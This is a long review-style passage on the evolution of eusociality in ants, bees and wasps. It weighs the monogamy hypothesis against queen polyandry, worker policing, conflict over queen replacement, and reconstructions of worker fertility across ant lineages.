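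Rees-Baylis and colleagues gave females in their model a fixed number of mates. They concede, in a passage Boomsma quotes against them, that if this number could evolve, single mating would plausibly evolve first and helping would follow. They add that direct benefits of mating with several males might prevent this. They replied to Boomsma that the evidence for monogamous ancestors is inconclusive. The comparison of 267 species all but rules out high polyandry at the origin of colonies, so their reply is easier to defend for an occasional second mate, which is all their model requires.

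The history probably favours Boomsma, but his objection does not refute the claim that single mating was unnecessary. Single mating could have come first every time without being required, and a model can show that another route was possible even if no species took it. The simulations show that helpers could evolve by such a route. They come closer to producing permanent castes than Boomsma allows, since some undersized daughters can hardly breed, but every lineage in the model keeps the ability to produce daughters that can.

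*Eusociality through conflict dissolution* (González-Forero and Peña, 2021) describes how coerced helping can become voluntary. Mothers with helpers can evolve higher fertility, which makes each helper more valuable. If the ratio of benefit to cost, *b*/*c*, rises far enough, helping becomes the daughter's best choice too, and the conflict disappears. This could also happen in a family with several fathers, but *b*/*c* would have to rise higher than in a family with one.

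### An experiment with paper wasps

All of this depends on how much early helpers added. Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025), in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, tried to measure this in *Polistes gallicus*, a paper wasp without physical castes. They collected 20 nests near Barcelona, each founded by a single female. To imitate daughters leaving to breed elsewhere, they removed about a quarter of the new workers from some nests as they emerged, about half from others, and none from the rest. They stopped when the first male appeared, which marks the switch from producing workers to producing males and future queens. Twelve nests survived to that stage, four from each treatment.

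The number of males and future queens rose linearly with the total number of workers a nest had produced, and each worker was about as productive in a large nest as in a small one. But output rose faster and faster with the proportion of daughters that stayed, because workers who emerge early help raise more workers.

Di Pietro and colleagues described this growth with equations. Each adult female adds 0.094 new individuals a day, a worker lives 19.2 days on average, and the switch comes 71 per cent of the way through a 97-day season. With these values, the equations give about 38 living workers at the switch if every daughter stays, 10 if three-quarters stay and fewer than 3 if half do. In the last case, workers die almost as fast as the nest replaces them.

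This compounding also explains how a helper can gain by staying even if she raises no more young per day than a solitary mother. She joins a nest that already has a foundress and perhaps other workers, and the extra workers she raises go on to raise more young. Over the season, her help can therefore add more siblings than the number of offspring she would have had alone.

The case for multiple mating depends on the shape of the curve. A queen with several mates is more likely to have at least one who carries a rare gene for helping, so more colonies have a few helpers but fewer have many. This is an advantage if the first few helpers contribute most of the benefit. In the paper wasps they contribute the least, so it is better for the gene to be concentrated in the daughters of a single father.

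To test this, Di Pietro and colleagues put the growth equations into a genetic model and changed the sex ratio to one more likely in a solitary ancestor. They followed a rare gene that makes daughters stay early in the season, in populations where queens had one, two or three mates. The gene spread most easily when queens had one mate. It could also spread with two or three if daily productivity was high enough, because faster growth multiplies the benefit of early helpers enough to outweigh the lower relatedness. But at the measured productivity of 0.094, it spread only under single mating.

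Even then, it spread only if colonies switched to producing males and future queens before about 70 per cent of the season had passed. The observed switch came at 71 per cent, roughly at that limit. Di Pietro and colleagues assume that the ancestors switched halfway through the season, well before the limit.

The result is tentative because it rests on 12 colonies from one place in one year. Paper wasps have also lived in colonies for about 50 million years, so their productivity may differ from that of a solitary ancestor. The model has to extrapolate for triple mating. When one of three mates carries the gene, only a third of the daughters inherit it from him, but no treatment left fewer than half of the daughters in the nest. The model also leaves out nest inheritance, which is how da Silva thinks helping may have begun.

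### Necessary or favourable

The models support the weaker claim that single mating widens the conditions under which helping can evolve. The threshold for helping is lowest under single mating in the simple formula, in Quiñones and Pen's model with two broods and in the paper wasp model. Davies and Gardner's analysis also favours single mating once spite is set aside. Single mating is not strictly necessary in any of these models, because a large enough gain from helping can always make up for additional fathers.

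Quiñones and Pen's model shows why single mating might matter most at the last step, the evolution of permanent workers. As helping spreads, mothers evolve to produce only daughters in spring. Those daughters have no males to mate with, so they become lifelong workers. With no spring males to compete with the summer ones, brothers regain their full value and the threshold returns to 2*k*/(*k* + 1). A lineage with two mates per queen might therefore evolve part-time helpers while the threshold is between 1 and 1.33, then stall because permanent workers require the full 1.33. This fits Boomsma's distinction between helpers and permanent castes. A gain of more than a third would still allow permanent workers to evolve.

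The strict version assumes that gains could be arbitrarily small, but Di Pietro and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they were. Some social insects have effective breeding populations as small as 100. At that size, whether a gene with an advantage of less than about 1 per cent spreads or disappears is mostly due to chance. The gains that built the first castes were therefore probably large enough for those castes to evolve even if the mothers in some families had a second mate.

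The best defence of strict necessity is that a permanent caste cannot respond to a change in conditions. A worker who can never leave must help even in poor years, when helping may add very little. The average gain from helping could be large even if leaving would have been better in many years. A threshold of 1 is much easier to meet year after year than one of 1.33. None of these models lets conditions change from year to year, so none tests this argument. Until one does, Boomsma's 2013 phrase "universally necessary" fairly describes the known origins of permanent castes, but it is unproven as a claim about what evolution could have done.

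## Why colonies of unmated workers can tolerate many fathers

Honeybee workers are related to the siblings they raise by about 0.27 on average, a little over half the figure for a family with one father. Colonies survived when queens began to take a dozen mates, even though daughters may have first stayed to help because their siblings were close relatives. The usual explanation is that by then a worker had little to gain from doing anything else.

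### What a worker gives up by helping

When a queen mates with more males, her daughters are less related to their siblings on average, so a daughter who could leave or replace her mother gains less from helping to raise them. But if she loses most of her chance to breed, helping can still be the better choice at a level of relatedness that would once have favored leaving.

Take a helper who raises 1.5 siblings for each offspring she would have had by leaving:

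| Situation | Helping | Leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One father | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Help |
| Ten fathers | 1.5 × 0.275 = 0.41 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Leave |
| Ten fathers, and leaving would yield only 0.2 offspring | 1.5 × 0.275 = 0.41 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | Help |

The figure of 0.2 is lower than it needs to be. However many fathers there are, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings never falls below 0.25, so helping is worth at least 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. Helping is therefore better than leaving once a worker who leaves can expect fewer than 0.75 offspring, down from one.

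Davies and Gardner give a general condition for when a daughter does better to help than to disperse. Helping is better if dispersing would lose her more than (*k* − 1)/2*k* of her expected offspring, where *k* is the number of males her mother mated with. This threshold is zero with one father, 0.25 with two and 0.45 with ten. It is always below one half, so a daughter who would lose more than half of her expected offspring by dispersing does better to help, however many fathers there are.

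A shortage of nest sites, or a high death rate among females living alone, would lower the value of leaving just as an inability to mate does. But shortages end, and a queen who stores sperm for life cannot reduce the number of her mates when they do. Her daughters would then be raising half-sisters when leaving had become worthwhile. A worker who cannot mate has poor prospects as a breeder every year, which makes her a much safer helper for a queen with many mates.

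### Selection when only the queen breeds

Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend the argument to the extreme case in which workers have no offspring. Their model has many colonies, each with one queen and a fixed number of sterile workers. They describe evolution with the Price equation, which measures selection as a covariance, so a gene becomes more common if its carriers tend to have more offspring than average.

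In most social groups, selection acts both between groups and within them. Some groups do better than others, and some members of a group have more offspring than their companions. Selection within groups is what rewards a member who takes more than she gives. If only the queen reproduces, there is no selection within the colony, and the equation reduces to

change in a gene's frequency = covariance (colony's reproductive success, queen's genes).

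Suppose a gene makes workers better at cooling the nest. The workers who carry it leave no offspring, so the gene can spread only if the queens of well-cooled nests also tend to carry it, which they will if queens and workers are related. Low relatedness weakens this association and slows the gene's spread, but selection still favors it. Hamilton's rule gives the same result. A worker with no offspring to lose has a cost *c* of zero, so *rb* > *c* becomes *rb* > 0, which holds for any beneficial act and any relatedness above zero.

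Twyman and Gardner use this result to justify describing a colony as if it were an agent trying to maximise its own reproduction. They prove six links between that description and the mathematics of selection. For example, if every colony is already doing as well as it can, no new gene can invade, and if no gene can spread, every colony must be doing as well as it can. The links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does, but when workers' genes are involved, the queen must be related to the workers for selection to improve the workers' contribution.

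That condition still holds when a queen has many mates. She is related to her daughters by 0.5 whether she mated once or twenty times, because each daughter gets half of her genes from her mother. The condition fails for ants that raise the brood of a parasite such as *Acromyrmex insinuator*. The parasite queen carries no recent copies of her host workers' genes, so selection cannot make those workers better at serving her.

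Twyman and Gardner use this to explain why so many lineages evolved multiple mating after their workers had become permanent. Relatedness no longer had to stay high, so queens could take more mates if that helped the colony. Twyman and Gardner defer to the monogamy hypothesis on how permanent workers first evolved.

The model requires a single queen and workers that lay no eggs, and most species do not meet both conditions. Twyman and Gardner write that biologists have described a complete monopoly on reproduction by one queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. Those ants may be a large group, given that 42 per cent of the species Turner and colleagues classified have completely sterile workers, although that figure does not account for the number of queens per colony. A bigger problem is that the queens of some stingless bees that meet the model's assumptions mate only once, while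 honeybee queens mate with many males even though their workers can lay eggs.

Once workers have sons, selection operates within the colony again and all six links fail, in the strict mathematical sense that the colony's success alone no longer predicts which genes will spread. They fail whether one male in a thousand is a worker's son or half are. How far a real colony departs from the model, however, depends on how many sons its workers raise.

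### Sons, nephews and brothers

However many fathers there are, a worker gains, egg for egg, by replacing one of the queen's sons with one of her own. Her interest in other workers' sons is more variable. A sister passes half of her genes to her son, so a worker's relatedness to him is half of her relatedness to the sister:

*r*(sister's son) = 1/2 × (0.25 + 0.5/*k*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*k*.

| Effective mates of the queen (*k*) | Own son | Sister's son | Brother |
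|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| very large | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's sons when they all share one father, but the reverse is true when there are more than two effective fathers. Each worker then gains by laying her own eggs and eating those of other workers. If all workers do this, few of their eggs survive. This worker policing needs no leader and no general preference for the queen, and the relatedness argument for it becomes stronger as the number of fathers increases. Genetic diversity can therefore help hold the colony together, although it would be expected to weaken it.

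Queens have their own reason to destroy workers' eggs. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* explains that a queen is related to her sons by 1/2 but to her daughters' sons by only 1/4. This difference does not depend on how many mates she had. However, a single queen can watch only a limited number of workers, and queen policing is most common in small colonies.

#### How many workers would lay if nobody stopped them

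Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how much work policing has to do. They consider a colony with *e* egg-laying workers, who do no other work, and *w* workers who do not lay. A worker who switches to laying replaces some average males with her own sons, but the colony loses about 1/*w* of its productivity. She gains from switching if

(1/*e*) × (*r*(son) − *r*(male)) > (1/*w*) × (*r*(sister) + *r*(male)),

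where *r*(male) is her relatedness to the average male in the colony. The more workers already lay, the smaller each one's share of the sons, so the number of layers settles where the two sides are equal. The proportion laying is then

*e*/(*e* + *w*) = (*r*(son) − *r*(male)) / (*r*(sister) + *r*(son)).

In a large colony without policing, nearly all males would be workers' sons, so Ratnieks and Wenseleers weight relatedness by the long-term reproductive value of each sex. On that scale, a worker's own son counts as 1, and the average male counts the same as a sister. The formula then simplifies to (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness between workers. Under this formula, 14 per cent of workers would lay eggs if the colony had one father, 33 per cent if it had two and 54 per cent if it had ten.

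Extra fathers greatly weaken workers' genetic incentive not to lay eggs. A honeybee colony would be in serious trouble if half its workers laid instead of foraging, but in real colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand tries. Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that policing, rather than relatedness, can explain this restraint. When a worker lays, the colony still loses her labour, but if other workers eat nearly all her eggs she gains almost nothing, so selection favours workers who do not try.

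### The evidence on policing

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this with nine wasp species and the honeybee, the only ten species for which they had all the necessary figures. They measured policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. For some species they used trials lasting about a day, and for others they compared the proportion of workers' sons among eggs with the proportion among older males. They counted a worker as reproductive if her ovaries contained an egg at least half the size of a mature one. The table shows seven of the ten species.

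| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing effectiveness (%) | Reproductive workers, queen present (%) | Reproductive workers, queen absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41 | 32 | 26 |
| *Dolichovespula norwegica* | 0.71 | 94 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Hornet *Vespa crabro* | 0.68 | 98 | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| Yellowjacket *Vespula rufa* | 0.58 | 72 | 9.2 | 20.0 |
| Yellowjacket *Vespula vulgaris* | 0.51 | 100 | 1.0 | 29.7 |
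| Yellowjacket *Vespula germanica* | 0.46 | 100 | 1.6 | 31.7 |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98 | 0.07 | 36.4 |

Across the ten species, fewer workers were reproductive where policing was more effective (correlation −0.94, *P* = 0.00004). In colonies with a queen, more workers were reproductive where relatedness was higher (0.82, *P* = 0.004), the opposite of what Hamilton's rule might suggest. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, fewer workers were reproductive where relatedness was higher (−0.79, *P* = 0.007). All three correlations remained significant after a correction for shared ancestry.

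The reversal suggests that relatedness still promotes restraint, as kin selection predicts, but that policing hides the effect in normal colonies because policing is strongest where relatedness is lowest. Of the species compared, honeybees have the most egg-laying workers when the queen is gone and the fewest when she is present.

Ten species is a small sample, though, and *Polistes chinensis* is an outlier with the highest relatedness, the least policing and by far the most egg-layers. It is also the only one of the ten without distinct castes. In *Dolichovespula norwegica*, workers' eggs rarely survive, yet the proportion of reproductive workers is the same with or without a queen, so policing does not seem to deter them. Removing a queen also ends both policing and the supply of new sisters, and a worker with no sisters left to raise has less reason to work.

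#### A survey that found no effect of relatedness

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, had compared 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps) and reached a different conclusion. They used genetic studies to find the proportion of males that were workers' sons in colonies with a queen, and included only species whose workers have ovaries. If relatedness explains policing, that proportion should be high where workers are more closely related to nephews than to brothers, and low where the reverse is true.

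They found no significant relationship. The trend was slightly opposite to the predicted direction (*P* = 0.13), and the sample was large enough that they would probably have detected a strong effect. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those species workers produced less than 10 per cent of the males. In the hornet *Vespa crabro*, for example, queens mate with one male, but workers still police each other and the queen produces all the males.

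Hammond and Keller proposed that workers police mainly because unchecked egg-laying harms the colony. Laying workers spend time fighting and tending their ovaries when they could be foraging, and the colony ends up with more male larvae than it can feed. A worker can therefore gain by destroying eggs even when they are her nephews. In a colony with one father, she loses 0.125 in relatedness each time a brother (0.25) replaces a nephew (0.375). Her relatedness to a full sister is 0.75, so one extra sister raised for every six eggs destroyed offsets the loss.

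The survey is weaker evidence on colonies with many fathers than its size suggests. If workers were more closely related to nephews in 43 of the 50 species, relatedness could have favoured policing in only the other seven. Workers produced less than 10 per cent of the males in 36 species (72 per cent). Thirty of these are among the 43 where relatedness does not predict this result, which leaves six of the seven where it does. The difference is in the expected direction, but seven species are far too few to establish it.

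Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a later analysis of over 100 species that did find more policing and fewer workers' sons where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons. They accept that much of the variation remains unexplained, especially why workers almost never reproduce in many species with singly mated queens. Evidence from within species is also mixed. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police only in colonies whose queen mated more than once, as the relatedness argument predicts. But Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which the pattern of male parentage contradicts it. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) still described the precise conditions for policing to evolve as unclear.

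Both explanations are probably right about some species. Relatedness alone begins to favour policing at two effective mates, but the resources lost to worker reproduction can favour it well below that number. Both explanations predict policing in a honeybee colony, so their relative importance makes little difference to explaining how colonies survive many fathers. It matters more for the idea that diversity holds colonies together. If workers police mostly to save the colony's resources, they would do so even with one father, and extra fathers would only add to an existing motive.

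#### Ways around policing

Policing also selects for workers that can escape it. Parasitic Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other workers do not remove, possibly because a chemical on the eggs imitates the queen's mark. Workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, who does most of the policing in their colonies.

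Extra fathers may make this last response less common. In a colony with one father, a worker who does not lay still gains if her sisters' sons replace the queen's. All the workers can therefore benefit from the queen's death once she has produced enough new workers and queens. With ten fathers, only the workers who lay would gain. Bourke cites Loope's finding that queen killing in a social wasp is linked to high relatedness among workers.

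### Which larvae become queens

The argument so far assumes that most females will become workers. An adult honeybee worker has lost the chance to mate, but as a larva she could still have become a queen, and she had more to gain from doing so if the colony had more fathers.

For bees that found new colonies by swarming, Ratnieks and Wenseleers give the proportion of female larvae that would become queens if larvae controlled their own development as (1 − *r*(sister))/(1 + *r*(brother)). With *r*(brother) at 0.25, the proportion is 20 per cent with one father and 56 per cent with ten. A honeybee colony needs only a few queens a year, and about one female larva in 10,000 becomes one. Adult workers control the outcome by raising queens in special large cells and giving the other larvae too little food to become queens.

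In *Melipona* stingless bees the adults have no such control, because future queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells. Up to 20 per cent of females become queens, close to the share predicted for colonies with one father. The workers kill most of these queens because the colony does not need them. Other stingless bees raise queens in larger cells, but some larvae in worker cells develop into dwarf queens. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, 86 per cent of the queens reared are dwarfs, though dwarfs head only 22 per cent of colonies.

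If *Melipona* queens mated with ten males, the same formula would predict that more than half of their daughters would become surplus queens. This may be another reason, besides the risk of sterile males, why queens in this genus have stayed with one mate. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the general point that a colony with many fathers needs both unmated adult workers and some way to stop its larvae from becoming surplus queens.

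Having many fathers in a colony could also create conflict among workers over which new queens to raise, but this never seems to happen. Each worker should prefer to raise a full sister, related to her by 0.75, over a half-sister, related by 0.25, so a colony with ten fathers could divide into ten competing families. Bourke explains that workers do not divide this way because they cannot effectively tell full sisters from half-sisters inside the nest.

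### The conflict over replacing the queen

Bourke argues more broadly that conflict was important from the beginning, even in families with one father. He points out that a daughter's decision to help is separate from her giving up the chance to replace her mother. Under single mating, every daughter is related equally to siblings and offspring, so family members have no conflict over whether she helps, but they do have a conflict over whether she gives up that chance.

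Suppose a worker mates with an outside male and takes over the nest. If the family has one father, she replaces siblings (average relatedness 0.5) with offspring (0.5), so she neither gains nor loses. Her mother loses because grandchildren (0.25) replace offspring (0.5). The other workers lose because nieces and nephews (0.375 in ants, bees and wasps) replace siblings (0.5 on average), and each of them would do better as the usurper herself.

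Bourke works this out only for one father, but the earlier formulas extend it to any number:

| Effective mates of the old queen | Usurper's gain per offspring | Each other worker's loss per offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| very large | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The usurper's gain is 0.5 minus her average relatedness to siblings, which is 0.25 + 0.25/*k*, so it grows with the number of fathers, *k*. The other workers' loss stays the same, because extra fathers lower their relatedness to siblings and to nieces and nephews by equal amounts. Many fathers would therefore give every worker who can mate a strong reason to overthrow her mother, without giving her sisters any more reason to stop her. In the conflict over sons, by contrast, extra fathers give workers more reason to police each other. The stronger incentive to usurp may be the best explanation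 of why high polyandry and workers that can mate are not found together. Workers that cannot mate cannot replace their mother in this way, so their colonies can have many fathers without creating this conflict.

Early workers also had reasons to keep the ability to mate. Bourke argues that the first colonies would have been small, with queens who did not live much longer than their workers, so a worker had few rivals and a fair chance of inheriting the colony. He expects selection to have preserved workers' ability to mate until colonies grew so large that a worker was unlikely to become queen. On his account, less conflict made colonies more productive and so larger, which lowered each worker's chance of becoming queen and reduced conflict further. This feedback would also help keep the benefit of helping above its cost for many generations, a condition that the monogamy hypothesis requires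 but does not explain.

Boomsma sees almost no role for conflict in the origin of permanent workers. Bourke summarises his 2022 book as arguing that permanent castes arose only in closed families, where no genes entered after the founding pair had mated. A daughter in such a family does not mate with an outsider and stay, so she cannot replace the queen and there is no succession to fight over. Whole generations of daughters became workers together because helping passed on slightly more of their genes than leaving. Boomsma has since repeated that there is no basis for assuming that permanent castes arose from societies in which females could switch between helping and breeding. On this view, policing came later and only refined colonies that were already superorganisms.

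Bourke doubts that families were closed from the start. Females of many solitary bees and wasps mate near their nests, and in societies without fixed castes, helpers often mate and then succeed the breeder. He suggests that closure evolved gradually as workers lost the ability to mate, making it a result of the transition rather than a condition for it. Bumblebee and yellowjacket workers still have sperm-storage organs, which supports his view, since a sudden and complete commitment to working should have left less of these organs. This evidence is not decisive, because an organ can persist long after it has lost its use.

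Boomsma and Bourke also disagree about established colonies. Boomsma holds that their members may quarrel over, for instance, how to divide resources between sons and daughters, but not over gathering those resources. Bourke gives several counterexamples. Workers that may lay eggs later do less work now, some bumblebee workers leave home to lay in other colonies, and every larva that becomes a surplus queen leaves the colony with one fewer forager. Boomsma could reply that no known superorganism has broken up because of such conflicts. But Bourke points out that lineages that did break up may have died out, in which case biologists would see only the ones that kept conflict under control.

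Bourke has the stronger case on established colonies, the part of the dispute that bears on multiple mating. Once workers stopped mating, colonies no longer faced the conflict that many fathers would have worsened most. Conflicts over sons and the fate of larvae remained. Extra fathers intensify these too, and honeybees need constant egg-eating and control of food to contain them. Neither account has much direct evidence on how permanent workers first arose, because no living species is known to be at that stage.

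### What colonies gain from many fathers

Even if a colony can tolerate many fathers, its queen would not mate a dozen times unless she or the colony gained something from it. Mating takes time and exposes her to predators and disease.

Twyman and Gardner suggest that queens mate with several males to get enough sperm. A queen who mates only at the start of her life and then lays eggs for years may run short, and sperm from several males could let her produce a larger workforce. This fits the large colonies of honeybees, army ants and leaf-cutters, but one male could in principle supply more sperm, and stingless bee queens head large colonies after mating with a single male.

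Other proposals depend on the fathers being genetically different. Workers with different fathers may vary in their resistance to disease, so an infection that spreads easily through one group of full sisters spreads more slowly through the whole colony. They may also respond to different levels of heat, hunger or disorder, so a few start on a task early and the rest join only if the problem gets worse. Having many mates also spreads the risk of sterile males, as in Kronauer and colleagues' explanation of why honeybees and stingless bees differ.

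Policing could itself benefit the queen, since it replaces grandsons with sons. But relatedness gives workers no reason to prefer her sons until she has more than two effective mates, so this benefit cannot explain why a queen with one mate would take a second. It could help keep the number of mates high once something else had raised it.

Most of the loss in relatedness comes with a queen's first few extra mates, so even a small improvement in her colony's health or growth can push her number of mates well beyond ten, provided that the extra mating flights do not kill her.

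## Does the order show that the loss was required?

Queens came to mate with many males only after workers had lost the ability to mate, or at about the same time. The claim that high polyandry could not have evolved in a colony whose workers still mated is much stronger, because it also covers histories that never happened. How well the observed order supports that claim depends partly on how surprising the order would be if the two changes were unrelated.

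### Base rates

Olejarz and colleagues illustrate this point with haplodiploidy. All ants, bees and wasps are haplodiploid, so all eight origins of colony life in the 2008 comparison took place in haplodiploid ancestors. This doesn't show that colonies need haplodiploidy, because no other kind of ancestor was available. They argue that the same may be true of single mating. If most females in the ancestral groups mated once anyway, colonies would have begun in families with a once-mated mother, whatever the reason for helping.

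The strength of this objection depends on what share of the solitary lineages that might have evolved colonies were monandrous. If that share was *q*, and mating had no influence on which lineages evolved colonies, the chance that all eight origins would be monandrous is *q*⁸.

| Monandrous share of possible ancestors (*q*) | Chance of eight monandrous origins out of eight |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
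| 80 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 66 per cent |

The eight origins would be strong evidence that single mating mattered if 50 per cent of the ancestors were monandrous, but hardly any evidence if 90 per cent were. Olejarz and colleagues think that most of the ancestors were monandrous, which would put the true percentage in the lower rows.

One reply, from Davies and Gardner, is that monogamy is associated with helping siblings in birds and mammals as well as in insects. Few mammals are monogamous, so a high base rate of monogamy cannot explain the association in mammals. But helpers in birds and mammals can usually still breed, so this evidence concerns the start of helping, and we can infer little from it about permanent workers.

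Downing, Cornwallis and Griffin address this question more directly in *How to make a sterile helper*. They propose that helpers lose the ability to mate only where parents are monogamous and generations overlap completely, and they report that sterile helpers consistently evolve where both conditions hold. A high base rate of monogamy alone would not produce that pattern. The pattern is better evidence that the two conditions together are sufficient than that each is necessary, because testing whether a condition is necessary requires looking at cases where it is missing.

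The best reply to the base-rate objection is that it applies to how colonies began, while the second half of the 2008 result, the claim about order, concerns what queens did afterwards. Sweat bees, hover wasps and paper wasps provide a comparison group for that claim, because they live in colonies and have helpers that can mate. Some of their queens mate with a second male, so they are not limited to one. Yet high polyandry evolved nine times in lineages with unmated workers and, as far as anyone knows, never in these groups.

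That comparison also has to allow for a base rate, though, because high polyandry had more opportunities to arise in lineages with unmated workers. About four-fifths of living species in the colony-living lineages have such workers, if 89 per cent of ants and all corbiculate bees do and sweat bees and wasps do not. If high polyandry were equally likely to arise in any species, the chance that all nine origins would fall among those four-fifths would be 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent. But counting species is a crude way to measure opportunity, which depends on the total time lineages have spent in each condition. Paper wasps, which lack such workers, have lived in colonies for about 50 million years. If the time were evenly split between the two conditions, the chance would drop to 0.2 per cent. Nobody has estimated the actual split, so the order could be a mild coincidence or a very unlikely one.

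### How few losses the claim rests on

The nine origins of high polyandry are also less independent than this calculation requires, because they follow only about four losses of worker mating. In the ant genus *Pachycondyla*, both changes fall on the same stretch of the evolutionary tree, and the same may be true in honeybees. The loss therefore clearly came first only in the yellowjackets and hornets and in the non-ponerine ants. For the yellowjackets, this order also depends on the assumption that workers with an intact spermatheca cannot mate.

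So the claim that the loss came before polyandry rests on two events, one of them doubtful. Several of polyandry's nine origins follow a single loss near the base of the non-ponerine ants, and any other trait that this ancestor passed on could have made polyandry possible instead.

Turner ran into the same difficulty in her thesis while studying a different cause. She asked whether helpers are more likely to lose mating when colonies form from a mother and her daughters than when females of one generation join forces. Among bees and wasps, helpers did not mate in 43 per cent of the species with mother-daughter groups and in only 8 per cent of the others. The difference was far from statistically significant once she allowed for shared ancestry. All but six of the species without helper mating belonged to one subfamily, the yellowjackets and hornets. Adding ants did not help, because every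 ant species left in the analysis had mother-daughter groups.

### Ant workers that regained the ability to mate

Ants are the best place to look for more independent changes. Turner and colleagues sorted 546 ant species into four grades of worker fertility, and Turner's thesis describes the anatomy behind the grades.

| Grade | Worker's possible offspring | Anatomy | Share of species |
|---|---|---|---|
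| 1. Full | Sons and daughters, with no more fertile caste in the species | Complete | 11 per cent, together with grade 2 |
| 2. Reduced | Sons and daughters, but fewer than a queen | Fewer ovarioles | See grade 1 |
| 3. Sons only | Sons | No spermatheca | 47 per cent |
| 4. None | None | No ovaries | 42 per cent |

Turner and colleagues excluded the clonal species and compared several models of how species move between grades. In the best model, lineages mostly move one grade at a time, in either direction. The exception is a direct jump from full fertility to none, which could instead be a series of steps too quick to detect.

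They used this scheme to reconstruct the history of worker fertility in 389 species on 400 versions of the ant family tree. On average, workers lost the ability to reproduce sexually 16 times and regained it 5 times. Complete sterility evolved 17 times and disappeared 20 times. It can disappear more often than it evolves because one sterile ancestor can have several descendants whose workers recover some fertility.

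If these figures are roughly right, a lineage can lose an unmated worker caste after evolving one. Turner concludes in her thesis that, if sterile helpers define a superorganism, a lineage can stop being one. She also warns against calling such a change a reversion, because ants that now breed through mated workers have not necessarily returned to the way their ancestors lived.

#### How secure the regains are

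All the models that Turner and colleagues describe allow regains. A history without regains would need more separate losses to explain the same living species, and the obvious check is to measure how much worse that history fits. Until someone does this, the five regains are an inference from a model that allows them, and it has not been shown that the data require them.

The family tree is another weak point. Biologists have dated DNA trees of ants only down to the genus level, so the arrangement of species within a genus varies widely across the 400 versions of the tree. This is a problem only in genera where some workers mate and others do not. There, a wrong arrangement can separate close relatives and suggest gains and losses that never happened. Using many trees shows this uncertainty but cannot remove it.

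The answer depends most on the common ancestor of living ants, at the root of the tree. Turner and colleagues put the probability that its workers had full fertility at 0.59, reduced fertility at 0.11, sons only at 0.11 and complete sterility at 0.13. The probability that these workers could mate is therefore about 0.70, but the credible interval for every grade reaches almost to zero. If the ancestor's workers could not mate, some of the ants that seem to have kept the ability must have regained it, so it was regained more than five times. In every ant lineage where queens mate with many males, they would then have started doing so after the loss, simply because the loss was older than all living ants.

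The definition of full fertility adds to the doubt. A species counts as grade 1 when it has no caste more fertile than its workers, so it can move from grade 2 to grade 1 by losing its queens, with no change in the workers. Turner notes that several ant species have lost their queen caste and now breed through mated workers. The reconstruction nonetheless gives them the same grade as a hypothetical ancestor that had not yet evolved a distinct queen. The definition does not affect the count of 5 regains and 16 losses, which depends only on whether workers can mate.

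The behaviour of the ancestral ant workers is clearer. Turner and colleagues estimate a probability of 0.78 (interval 0.50 to 0.99) that these workers had no offspring while a breeder was present. Ant workers had probably stopped breeding in practice long before they lost the anatomy for it.

#### Regains under high polyandry

Nonacs made a prediction in 2019 that these regains could test. Sterile workers still carry all the genes that a queen uses to reproduce. If selection favours sterility only in families with one father, mutations that restore workers' fertility should spread in just those lineages where queens have begun to take more mates and relatedness has fallen. Nonacs thought it odd that biologists had found many shifts to multiple mating but no recorded rise in conflict after them, as if Hamilton's rule worked in only one direction.

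No regain of worker mating is known from a highly polyandrous lineage. The evidence is indirect, because Turner and colleagues give the five regains as an average over 400 trees and don't assign them to named lineages. Workers cannot mate in army ants, leaf-cutters, harvester ants or *Cataglyphis*. Regains occurred mainly in lineages with small colonies, whereas high polyandry is more common in lineages with large colonies.

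This counts only slightly against Nonacs's prediction. A third of living ant species with mating data are highly polyandrous, and the share was surely lower in the past. If a third of lineages had been highly polyandrous throughout, the chance that five regains would all occur in other lineages would be (2/3)⁵, or 13 per cent, and a lower share makes that chance higher. The usurpation argument also gives a reason to expect this absence. A worker who recovered the ability to mate in a colony with ten fathers would gain a great deal by replacing her mother, and the colony might not survive many such workers.

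### No correlation with the number of mates

Turner and colleagues also tested directly whether worker fertility is related to the queen's number of mates. They found no relationship in the 60 species with both kinds of data. The 95 per cent interval for the effect ran from −0.66 to 0.68. Their measure of significance was 0.95, which means that a positive and a negative effect were about equally likely in the analysis.

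Differences between the two tests may explain why this seems to contradict the three significant results of 2008. Hughes and colleagues compared species whose workers can mate with species whose workers cannot, across ants, bees and wasps. Turner and colleagues studied only ants and compared four grades of fertility. Nearly nine in ten ant species fall into the two lowest grades, so most of their comparison is between workers that can have sons and workers that can have no offspring. That difference doesn't test the claim about order, which concerns only the line between grades 2 and 3.

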